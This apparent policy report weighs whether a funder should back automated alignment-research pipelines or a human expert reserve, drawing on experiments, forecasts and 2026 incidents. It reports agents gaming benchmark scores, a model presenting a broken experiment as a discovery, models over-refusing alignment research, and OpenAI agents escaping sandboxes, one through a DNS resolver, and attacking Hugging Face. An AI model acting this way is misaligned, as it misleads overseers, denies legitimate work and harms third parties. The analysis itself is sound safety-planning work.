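These tests measured different things. A vague direction keeps agents from all trying the same approach and leaves each one free to find out what works. A written proposal commits an agent to one method at the start, which helps only if that method is better than the one the agent would have chosen. Wen and colleagues also tried giving agents a large pool of specific ideas prepared in advance, and the agents did much worse than with vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but did not work, and the agents used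 compute on them that they could have used elsewhere. Claude had written the pool, so the result is weak evidence about human proposals, but those could fail for the same reason.

The problems differed as well. On weak-to-strong training, most published methods had a PGR of only about 0.2, so agents that stayed close to familiar approaches could miss large gains. For several of the ten failures, the literature already contained a promising remedy. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on an approach published in 2023. The agents kept improving even as their ideas became slightly less varied. They also used a newer model, which may have needed less help.

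Neither experiment shows that agents can do without human ideas. In the August experiment, every agent had access to the survey of published research, whether or not it also had a researcher's proposal. When the team removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%. That was a single run, but it suggests the agents were getting much of their human guidance from published papers.

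The funder therefore has less reason to pay for the stock of detailed proposals that Hobbhahn recommends when a problem is well measured. A researcher who knows the field could probably write nine vague directions in an afternoon. The benchmarks take much longer to build, and the agents cannot start without them.

### Research without a clear score

Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for poor judgement about which ideas are promising by trying many of them. This works when a computer can score 150 attempts overnight. Without automatic scoring, people have to read every attempt, and the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed on which of two proposals was better only about half the time.

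In October, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own everyday work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the standards they apply to each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

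The models did better at well-defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on response length that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

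A similar mistake could be dangerous in alignment research. Suppose an agent is testing whether a model lies, and a fault in the set-up cuts off the model's answers before it can say anything false. If the agent then reports that the model rarely lies, a developer might rely on the result. This fault would be easy to find if somebody looked for it, unlike the subtler errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

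Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. But Epoch dropped drawing a basic chart from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step.

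Anthropic's agents had an advantage over these models because they had a score that showed when an attempt had failed. The models at Epoch had to judge for themselves whether a piece of research was good enough, and GPT-6 Astra didn't notice that its pilot experiment was faulty. Epoch's research is mostly about trends in AI rather than alignment, and 11 tasks is a small sample. But planning experiments and interpreting the results take much the same skills in both fields.

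METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has found the same weakness in several models. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. The model solved some difficult software tasks that no public model METR had tried had solved. On an open-ended research task, however, it focused on the wrong measures of success and the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

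Evaluation design matters most for a pipeline because it produces the scores that agents need. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a skill close to judging a threat model or a safety case.

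The models are improving, though. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably, METR's staff might still not want to use a design that clears the bar.

These results are compatible with Hobbhahn's view that AI can take over the writing of evaluations early. Bloom's agents start from a person's description of the behaviour, whereas METR asked the models to come up with the evaluation themselves. Agents seem ready to do most of the work once they have a precise description, but they still need someone to provide it.

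Tests that cover AI research more broadly give a similar picture. David Owen of Epoch AI reports early evidence from a test called InnovationEval, and in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* he concludes that it can't. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) describes a set of 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields, including alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest overall score, at 19.3%, but that average includes fields as remote as chip design and law, so it is weak evidence about alignment in particular.

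Kan and colleagues also found that some models have safety filters that occasionally block alignment tasks, probably because research on deception or jailbreaks can look like an attempt to misuse the model. Africa mentioned internal evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute that Claude refused too much alignment research. Funders outside the AI companies should therefore try their tasks on several models and ask the companies for exemptions well before crunch time.

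### Which human work a reserve would duplicate

Africa lists five things that make research easier to automate: the results are easy to check, the task is well specified, feedback comes quickly, there is plenty of training data, and the work draws on few fields. The two Anthropic experiments suggest that ease of checking matters a great deal. Africa had expected open-ended technical work to take AI longer, but a month after his forecast, Wen and colleagues published training methods that their agents had invented. Those agents had a score to work towards, which much open-ended research lacks.

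| Work | What AI has managed so far | Would a reserve duplicate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running known tests, implementing described methods | Agents already do much of this, and Africa expected them to do nearly all of it by March 2027 | Yes |
| Finding a training method when good benchmarks exist | Agents beat people in both Anthropic experiments, though the contests were uneven | Yes |
| Making a method work on a commercial model | One failure and one promising early result | Partly |
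| Designing a new kind of evaluation | METR's staff found no design useful, but recent models are close to its bar | Not yet |
| Planning experiments and interpreting results | No model met Epoch's standard for employees | No |
| Turning a vague worry into a precise question | AI can suggest versions, but Africa thinks people must choose between them | No |
| Judging threat models and safety cases | Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments | No |

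A reserve of machine learning engineers to run experiments at crunch time looks like poor value, as does a reserve of specialists to suggest fixes for failures that researchers can already measure. The 28 researchers in the August experiment had the background that an organiser would look for, and the agents found better ideas than theirs within a working day. The researchers might have done better with time to revise, and Chen and colleagues expect people to keep refining the agents' methods. But a funder can get hundreds of first attempts from agents for about the price of one researcher's day.

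The position is less clear for work on commercial models, where agents have had mixed results but outside experts may not help much either. The work requires understanding the company's training system and noticing, for instance, that a method is failing because the model's preferences are too weak. The company's engineers can do that better than a reservist who has never seen the system.

People are more useful where no benchmark exists. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. They suggest building a tool to turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. But someone would still have to notice the failure and recognise that it mattered. A security specialist reading agents' logs might spot a failure that an alignment researcher had never thought of.

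Security specialists could also look for weaknesses in a pipeline before agents find them. None of the researchers in the April experiment foresaw that agents would extract answers by changing one prediction at a time, but a security specialist might have. This work would suit a reservist because it would take only a few days for each new set of tasks.

The other work that a reserve would not duplicate is harder to staff. Outside philosophers and statisticians could examine the arguments in a safety case, but the few senior alignment researchers would still have to do most of the work of turning vague worries into research questions.

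Reservists would also need the newest models, whatever work they did. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. On a task like this, a reservist with only the older model would work at little more than half the speed of one with Fable 5.

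## How early each must start and how fast it loses value

A reservist who knows only last year's models would be at a disadvantage in crunch time, and so would a team with last year's software. A funder has to start early enough to finish before crunch time, but not so early that the work is out of date by then.

### How much time is left

Crunch time may be very close. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

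The main public measurement comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when METR includes models from every developer. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check most of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

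Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, which counts as met if the company observes or expects such a doubling. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a document published with Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says with some uncertainty that this model has not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the filing is about where the company expects its research to go. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

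Several forecasters have since brought their dates forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A year earlier, she had told 80,000 Hours that AI would probably surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s.

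Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now finds it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderately more likely that progress will then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing for experiments could still hold progress back, in which case crunch time would start soon but last longer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Respondents forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals on nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). Both forecasts assume this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. A quarter of the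 probability fell before 2039.

Both sets of dates could be right because the milestones are so different. A company could automate its own research decades before AI outperforms the best lawyers and accountants at an affordable price. Crunch time begins with the automation of AI research, so the earlier dates matter more here. The survey also closed in May, six months before METR's report, and one of its short-term forecasts was nearly out of date when it closed. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. METR reported 3.1 hours for one of Anthropic's models while the survey was still open.

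By Cotra's original definition, crunch time has not begun, since AI led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work in August. Under a looser definition, a doubling of the pace might already count. Waiting for experts to agree on when it starts would be risky, because many didn't expect what METR found. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

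If crunch time were twenty years away, hardly any of the software built or people recruited now would still be useful by then, and a funder could keep most of its money invested. The choice between a pipeline and a reserve is urgent only if crunch time comes within a few years, so a funder choosing now should plan mainly for that case.

### Which parts of a pipeline last

Even if better AI eventually makes almost all of this preparation obsolete, as Hobbhahn expects, some parts will last much longer than others.

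Instructions about how agents should work probably go out of date fastest. While developing their agents, Wen and colleagues tried a fixed workflow in which an agent proposed ideas, made a plan, wrote the code, ran a quick test, trained the model in full, analysed the results and started again. Agents did better without it. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, agents following the workflow went through planning and into full training. Agents without it first ran a small experiment, and went on to full training only if the assumption held.

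The same team found that automatic search rules were a poor way to choose the next idea. A typical rule selects and varies ideas based only on their scores. If a run fails because training became unstable, the rule may discard a whole line of research, whereas a language model can read the training logs, correct the settings and try again. This advantage should grow as models improve, because the rule stays fixed.

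These findings come from development runs that the team did not confirm at full scale, and they don't show that all structure is harmful. Agents in Anthropic's August experiment had to write up each method and pass two checks before training, and they still beat the researchers' ideas. Rules against cheating will probably stay useful longer than advice on research, because a more capable agent needs less advice but could cheat more cleverly. A funder should therefore keep the scaffold simple and spend more on the checks.

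Scored problems last longer than scaffolds, but they can lose value because an agent learns something about the answers from every score it receives. An agent with precise scores could learn every answer to a yes-or-no test of 1,000 questions in at most 1,000 submissions after its first by changing one prediction at a time, as agents did in April. In an extreme case in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, an agent trained many versions of a model that differed only by chance, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation.

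A second test from a different source may not expose the problem. For maths and coding, the team had set aside other questions as a check, including problems from a well-known maths competition. Methods that exploited accidental patterns in the training data worked on those questions too. The team concluded that researchers should try agents' methods on entirely new datasets. Held-out tests therefore need to be stored and rationed. An unused test could remain useful for years, but using it to score hundreds of submissions may make it worthless within days.

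Tests also become too easy. In the April experiment, the agents did so well on the chat task that there was almost nothing left to gain. The measure is still usable, because researchers can calculate the gap in the same way with a new teacher, a larger model and fresh data.

How long a difficult task suite stays difficult depends on how fast AI improves. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length of task that recent models can complete doubles about every 3.5 months, which means it grows roughly tenfold a year. At that pace, models would go from completing one-hour tasks to completing eight-hour tasks in ten and a half months. This trend covers only coding, which AI companies concentrate on, so tasks that require judgement may stay difficult for longer. But Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

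From late 2023, Cotra ran a programme that awarded $25 million in grants for tests of AI agents. Its guidance, she told 80,000 Hours, warned applicants that their tasks were probably too easy even if they thought them hard enough. A funder of alignment tasks should give the same warning, and pay for new questions every few months instead of buying one large suite.

The most durable parts of a pipeline are probably the descriptions of what counts as a failure and the expert judgements used to check automated graders. A precise definition of what it means for a model to deceive someone doesn't become obsolete because the next model is better at programming. The definition could be wrong, but people are more likely to discover that if they start using it early.

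Records of past experiments may also stay useful. Human researchers usually publish what worked and leave out promising ideas that failed, whereas automated researchers record everything. Wen and colleagues suggest that later agents could search these records or train on them. Each record needs to include the model used, because an idea that fails on a small model may work on a larger one. Wen and colleagues think this could be true of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), which mostly failed on their small models.

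A computing agreement can also last for years, but only if it covers whichever model is newest, because access to one named model would lose most of its value at the next release. The price could also rise, since AI companies may want all available computing for themselves. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra suggested that a funder could own chips and rent them out until crunch time, or hold shares in companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia, since those shares should rise in value if computing becomes more expensive. Chips age as well, and their owner would still have to persuade an AI company to let its latest model run on them.

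### How quickly a reserve goes out of date

There is little direct evidence on how fast experts lose the skills that an alignment reserve would need. But if Anthropic's models are improving at twice the earlier rate, a reservist who last worked with them a year ago has missed as much progress as two years used to bring, roughly. Knowledge of how a particular model behaves would go out of date fastest, while the ability to design a controlled experiment or spot a hidden assumption should last much longer.

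Regular refreshers would help, but they are expensive. If 40 reservists spent two days every three months working with the newest models, that would total 320 person-days a year. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid the researchers in its August experiment, eight-hour days would bring the annual cost to $384,000, almost as much as the $425,000 Sentinel wanted for its whole emergency response programme. The funder would get more for its money if reservists spent those days on useful work, such as looking for loopholes in a new task suite.

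Members will also leave, and AI companies will want to hire many of the same people. Even a large funder can lose a whole team. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that when she considered taking over Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants in 2023, everyone who had previously worked on them had left. Some had gone to the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. A reservist who joins an AI company may do more for safety there, but the reserve still loses a member.

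If a fifth of the members left each year, a reserve of 40 would shrink to 32 after one year and about 20 after three. The number of complete teams would fall faster, because a team of five would have only about a one in three chance of keeping all its members for a year, assuming they left independently.

Trust is between particular people. Cotra used to develop her work by arguing about it with her manager, Holden Karnofsky. When he left, the remaining leaders had less time and knew less about AI, and she felt she was on her own. She stayed at the organisation and kept her skills, but had lost the working relationship that made her most effective. A replacement recruit can bring the right expertise to a reserve, but will need time to build that kind of relationship.

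Research judgement appears to carry over fairly well to new tasks. Cotra had worked at Open Philanthropy for more than six years, mostly on research, and had never led a grant. After FTX collapsed, hundreds of people feared losing grants that its foundation had promised them, and Open Philanthropy needed extra staff to handle their applications. Cotra made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks, though she couldn't examine any of them in much depth. She already knew the field and worked for the organisation, so this is better evidence for moving existing staff than for calling in outsiders.

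Wen and colleagues question how much research judgement matters if people care only about results, since trying a wide range of ideas may work as well as choosing wisely between them. That is plausible where a computer can score every attempt, but for the vaguer problems a reserve would work on, people still have to decide what counts as a good result.

Security clearances and agreements with employers don't go out of date when a new model is released. But an employer's agreement ends when the reservist changes jobs, so someone has to keep checking that each agreement is still in force.

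### What to start now

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra proposed that before crunch time, people should do the things that inherently take a long time and the things that AI will be comparatively worst at when crunch time comes. Her examples include factories and stockpiles for protection against pandemics, and public familiarity with the idea of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down. She thinks that familiarity would take years to develop.

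She expects AI to be best at work where success is visible quickly. A developer can train a model to write good proposals by asking people which ones they like. Training a model to carry out a year-long plan is much harder because each attempt takes a year to judge. It also takes a long time to judge success at negotiating with an employer, building a team, or finding out whether a new definition of deception is useful to researchers.

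Applied to a pipeline and a reserve, the rule gives roughly this timetable.

| Preparation | What takes the time | What reduces its value | When to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Programming, which AI does well | Each new model | Late, apart from a simple version |
| Test questions | Writing and checking them | Repeated use and better models | Now, with regular replacements |
| Descriptions of failures | Expert thought and debate | Finding out that they are wrong | Now |
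| Expert judgements | Experts' working hours | Leaks to the models under test | Now |
| Access to models and computing | Negotiation | New models the agreement doesn't cover | Now |
| Reservists' knowledge of current models | Practice with each model | Each new model | Just before activation, with refreshers |
| Trust within teams | Working together | Departures | Now |

The timetable starts with the parts of both options that depend on people's time and agreement, and leaves the scaffold and the reservists' training on particular models until later.

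The rule needs a limit when time is short, because a project is useless if it finishes after crunch time ends. One of Hobbhahn's commenters guessed that a full pipeline takes more than two years to set up. If so, a funder that began in December 2026 would finish at the end of 2028 at the earliest, about a year or more after Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. A funder should divide long projects into parts that are useful within a few months. Ten well-tested tasks by March would be more useful than a plan for a thousand. A team of six who have already worked together could be more useful next summer than 50 people still waiting for their employers' permission.

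### The case for waiting

If AI is improving this quickly, a funder might do better to save its money and let later models build the pipeline. Cotra's new essay supports this argument, because it suggests that AI speeds up researchers' work far more than it speeds up overall progress.

Progress in AI comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing for training. If better algorithms alone are to double the overall pace, they have to improve two to three times as fast as before. But researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, in which case the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in algorithmic progress:

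increase in labour = (2 to 3)² = 4 to 9 times

She then raises her estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, but stresses that it is very uncertain. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

At that rate, an engineer could build in one week a scaffold that would once have taken ten. Anyone who had spent the ten weeks earlier would have gained little beyond what the scaffold achieved in the meantime. Wen and colleagues' experience with fixed workflows strengthens the case for waiting, since an elaborate scaffold designed for current models could limit later ones.

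But an outside funder may not get the same increase. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford, who observes that AI companies have stronger models than they release and guesses that they use about 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders to run their AI.

Waiting also saves little time on work that AI can't speed up. Suppose a task suite takes four months of programming and two months for experts to agree on the answers. With AI that programs ten times as fast, the programming takes 12 days, but the experts still need two months. If the experts finish before crunch time, the suite can be ready 12 days into it. If everyone waits until crunch time to start, the suite will take almost two and a half months, a large part of a crunch time that lasts only six months. And if researchers can do ten days' work in a day, they would lose as much research during a two-month wait for the experts as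 they would have lost in 20 months before.

If a misaligned model built the whole pipeline, it could leave gaps in the tests that people later use to judge it. So people need at least a small set of tests that they wrote and checked before that model existed, with answers it has never seen.

Organisations find sudden changes difficult too. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she wants AI companies to steadily increase the share of their AI labour that goes to safety as models improve, so that they don't have to redirect everything at once. She also said that nobody should wait until crunch time to start using AI for this work. A funder that has only saved money will have to learn during crunch time which tasks agents exploit and which results people misread, things it would already know if it had been running a small pipeline.

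A funder could also delay recruitment until it knows which jobs AI still does badly. Cotra's experience gives some support to a short delay. She found it very hard to hire people for her grantmaking programme while her idea of it was still vague, and suspects she might have finished one round of grants faster alone. A reserve could have the same difficulty if it recruited dozens of experts before anyone had decided what they would do. But delay also leaves people less time to build trust, and AI will not make them trust each other ten times as fast. A funder could run the small trial now and recruit more people once the first group has found out what it needs.

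## Which can be relied on in a crisis

Both options could be unavailable in a crisis, even if a funder has prepared them in good time. AI companies might withhold their best models or charge too much for them. They might also use all their AI for something else, or stop using a model they no longer trust. Employers might refuse to release reservists, or nobody might be ready to give them work.

### Whether outsiders could get the best models

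Cotra told 80,000 Hours that outsiders could probably buy AI labour at the start of crunch time, if they could afford it. She expected the leading companies to be within about a month of each other, with little to stop rivals from catching up. A company that withheld its best model would lose sales, and its investors would object.

She was much less sure what would happen after that. A head start gives the leader a constant proportional lead when companies grow at a steady rate, but a growing one when growth accelerates. A company one month ahead leads by 2% if progress runs at 2% a month, and by 8% if it runs at 8%. A company with a large enough lead might keep its best system secret, use it to build the next one, and sell something just good enough to beat its competitors' products. It would lose less by doing this if its rivals were further behind.

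An outside pipeline would then have to run on a weaker model. The weaker model might be good enough for writing tests, but the researchers couldn't try those tests on the system that worried them. Outside experts would have the same problem. An agreement with a company would have to cover models that only its own staff use, because the company would not be selling this one.

OpenAI has made some progress towards this. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The rules deal in advance with matters that would take weeks to negotiate in a crisis, including the scope of the work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The arrangement is for assessment, so it wouldn't by itself give outsiders AI labour for their own alignment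 research.

### Hedging against the price of computing

A company might sell access but charge a very high price, because it can't use the computing it sells to build its next model. Shortages already affect ordinary customers. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing ones, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A funder that already had a contract might likewise fare better than one that tried to sign up during a crisis.

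The point of Cotra's suggested hedges, owning chips or shares that rise with the price of computing, is that the funder's wealth would grow along with its costs. If computing becomes p times as expensive and the hedged investments rise by the same factor, the funder can still afford this fraction of the computing it had planned to buy:

affordable fraction = h + (1 − h) / p

If the price quadruples, a funder that holds only cash can afford a quarter of what it planned, while one with half its money in investments that rise in proportion to the price can afford 62.5%.

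Shares are easy to sell, but their price depends on what investors expect chipmakers to earn over many years. After a serious accident, fear of new restrictions on AI might lead investors to sell, while safety researchers still had to pay high prices for computing. Chips are a better hedge in that respect because the funder owns the computing itself. But an AI company might refuse to let its latest models run on them in case somebody stole the models. The funder could then run only models that anyone can download, which usually lag behind the best commercial ones.

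Safer use of AI also costs more. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI doesn't pass this cost on to customers, but a funder that ran similar monitoring on its own chips would pay about as much for 100 monitored experiments as for 120 unmonitored ones.

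### Whether companies would use their AI for safety

None of these hedges affects what the companies do with their own AI labour, which will far exceed what an outsider can buy. When Cotra gave her interview, the companies' safety plans made no real commitment about how much of that labour would go to safety. She said they might prefer to use it to make products that people would pay for, or to gain enough power to challenge governments. She considered the second use evil but did not rule it out.

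The simplest prediction is that companies will assign automated researchers as they assign human ones, mostly to making AI more capable. Even so, if a company always gives 5% of its research labour to alignment, alignment work will grow as fast as the total. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also slow capabilities research more than alignment research. Whether 5% would be enough depends on how quickly alignment gets harder as models improve, which nobody knows.

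Outsiders would find it hard to force AI companies to spend a larger share of their resources on safety. Wiblin suggested a contract in which the companies all agreed to spend half their computing on safety, so that none would fall behind. Cotra thought it would probably run into serious antitrust problems. A law would need inspectors who could tell safety research from capabilities research, and she thought regulators lacked people with the technical knowledge to do this. She would at least like each company to report honestly how much human and AI labour it spends on each kind of research.

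Events in 2026 suggest that companies change their priorities after a serious enough incident. In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training and shifted resources towards safety. Anthropic also paused some training, and Fortune (2026) described the two rivals as apparently competing to show which was more attentive to safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI for defence, such as securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents, would be a primary focus of the company's deployment (quoted in Willison, 2026).

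This is only modest evidence that companies would redirect AI labour to alignment research. Much of the work was on containing and monitoring agents, and it followed a public embarrassment. A company whose models were improving quickly and causing no visible trouble would have much less reason to redirect its AI labour.

### What stopped during OpenAI's pause

AI labour can also disappear because a company stops trusting its own models or the systems that contain them. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training an agent to search for information in an offline copy of the web. The agent found it could still reach a DNS resolver, which turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*).

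OpenAI stopped that training run and later extended the halt to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Inference means running a trained model. OpenAI announced the wider halt on 25 September. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The wider halt therefore lasted between six and eleven days. The company's public services kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

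| Work at OpenAI | What happened |
|---|---|
| The training run in which the agent reached the internet | Stopped for good; OpenAI planned a new run |
| Other training and evaluation of the most capable models | Stopped |
| Internal use of those models with tools | Stopped |
| Internal use of those models without tools | Unclear |
| ChatGPT and paid access for outside developers | Continued |

The fourth row is unclear because OpenAI's report mentions only use with tools, "defined broadly", while OpenAI employee Micah Carroll wrote that all inference for the most capable models had stopped.

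An automated alignment researcher needs tools to run code and train models, so any that OpenAI had built on its most capable models would have stopped as well. An outside team that paid for access to a released model could have carried on. If, for example, AI lets a research group do ten days' work in one, losing it for eleven days would set the group back by more than three months of work at its old pace.

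The pause after the Hugging Face attack affected more than training. In August, many jobs were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which implies that some of it might otherwise have had to wait too. A company could decide in advance to give this work priority.

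Sometimes the model itself is unreliable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model trained for long tasks that OpenAI staff used internally on a small scale. The model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not predicted, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and restored limited use. A funder might want this kind of model for an alignment project lasting several weeks. Models whose behaviour causes no alarm could still make subtle errors in their research.

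A pipeline will be more dependable if it can switch to another company's model. Hugging Face defended itself with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Switching takes some preparation, because a score from one model may mean something different on another. The team should run the same few tasks on both models every month or so, before it has to rely on the second one.

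### Who would come when called

The experts who know most about a failing model usually work for the company that built it, so they would already be dealing with the crisis and could not help anyone else. Experts at rival companies might be busy checking whether their own models had the same fault, so a reserve could not count on them either.

Companies can move their own staff much more easily. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work after agents built on Claude broke out of test environments. That is three times the largest reserve ALERT planned. The engineers were already allowed to see the company's systems and did not need leave from another employer. But they could not check Anthropic independently, as an outside reserve might.

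Britain's National Health Service (NHS) tried to bring back trained people on a far larger scale in 2020, when it asked former staff to return for the COVID-19 pandemic. In late March, the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, gave temporary registration to nearly 12,000 doctors who had recently stopped practising. It registered them without waiting for them to apply, though they could opt out, so the figure doesn't measure how many wanted to work. According to British press reports at the end of the year, about 40,000 former health workers had offered to return and about 5,000, or one in eight, had got jobs.

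Some willing applicants were ineligible, older ones were at greater risk from the virus, and checks took time. Many hospitals also needed less outside help than they had expected, because they had cancelled routine operations and moved their own staff to COVID-19 wards. Paperwork was still an obstacle that winter, when retired doctors who offered to give vaccinations complained that they had to produce about twenty documents, including proof of training in preventing radicalisation.

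It was hard to find useful work even for volunteers who needed no medical training. The NHS asked for 250,000 members of the public to deliver medicine, drive patients and phone isolated people. About 750,000 signed up within days, and many then had little or nothing to do.

An alignment reserve could avoid some of these problems, since it would need only a few dozen people and could check them in advance. But most of the returning NHS staff had retired or left, so they had no current employer to hold them back. They also knew the job, since a nurse who has been away for three years still knows how a ward works, and the ward's staff know what to ask a nurse to do. A cryptographer arriving at an AI company has no such established role.

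Turnout greatly affects how many people an organiser must recruit. To get 20 people, a reserve would need about 22 members if 90% came, as ALERT hoped, but 40 if half came and 160 if only one in eight did. Members' decisions would also be linked. If ten reservists work for the same company and it cancels all leave, the reserve loses all ten. Organisers should therefore limit how many members they take from any one employer, even if that means turning down good candidates.

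### A company racing ahead

How much these weaknesses matter depends on the crisis. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose new system speeds up its AI research tenfold. The company's managers are unsure of their safeguards but fear that a less careful competitor will overtake them if they hold back. A few employees are worried but don't know whom in the government to contact.

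Outsiders might not realise that anything had happened, in which case nobody would activate the reserve. Reservists who did find out would have no right to enter the company, and an outside pipeline would be running on an older model. A pipeline that the company has already adopted is the most likely to work. The company's staff could set the new model to work on alignment tasks within days if their managers gave them enough computing power.

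The most useful agreement would therefore be with the company itself. The company could promise to spend a minimum share of its AI labour on alignment once AI had sped up its research by an agreed amount, and let outside assessors report whether it kept that promise. Wasil and colleagues recommend that the US government place auditors inside AI companies and set up a hotline staffed by people who understand AI emergencies. A company under enough pressure might still break its promise, but other people would know.

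### An agreed pause

Both options would work best if several companies or governments agreed to pause. Employers could release people more easily, and newcomers would have months to learn instead of days. The companies' own capabilities researchers would have less to do, so some of them could move to alignment. They would know the models far better than any reservist.

Cotra thinks people should use AI labour during a pause. She would prefer AI to keep improving slowly, because she worries that a complete stop would end in a sudden jump. Her plan allows for several short pauses, during which more of the world's AI labour would go into protective work.

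If the agreement banned only the training of more powerful models, automated researchers could continue to use existing ones. If it copied the terms of OpenAI's September halt, they would have to stop. Even a simple ban on training could hinder alignment research, because researchers often test a method by training a small model. The agreement should therefore exempt monitored alignment research on existing models and training runs below a certain size. Companies might pass off capabilities work as alignment research, so inspectors would have to look at the experiments themselves.

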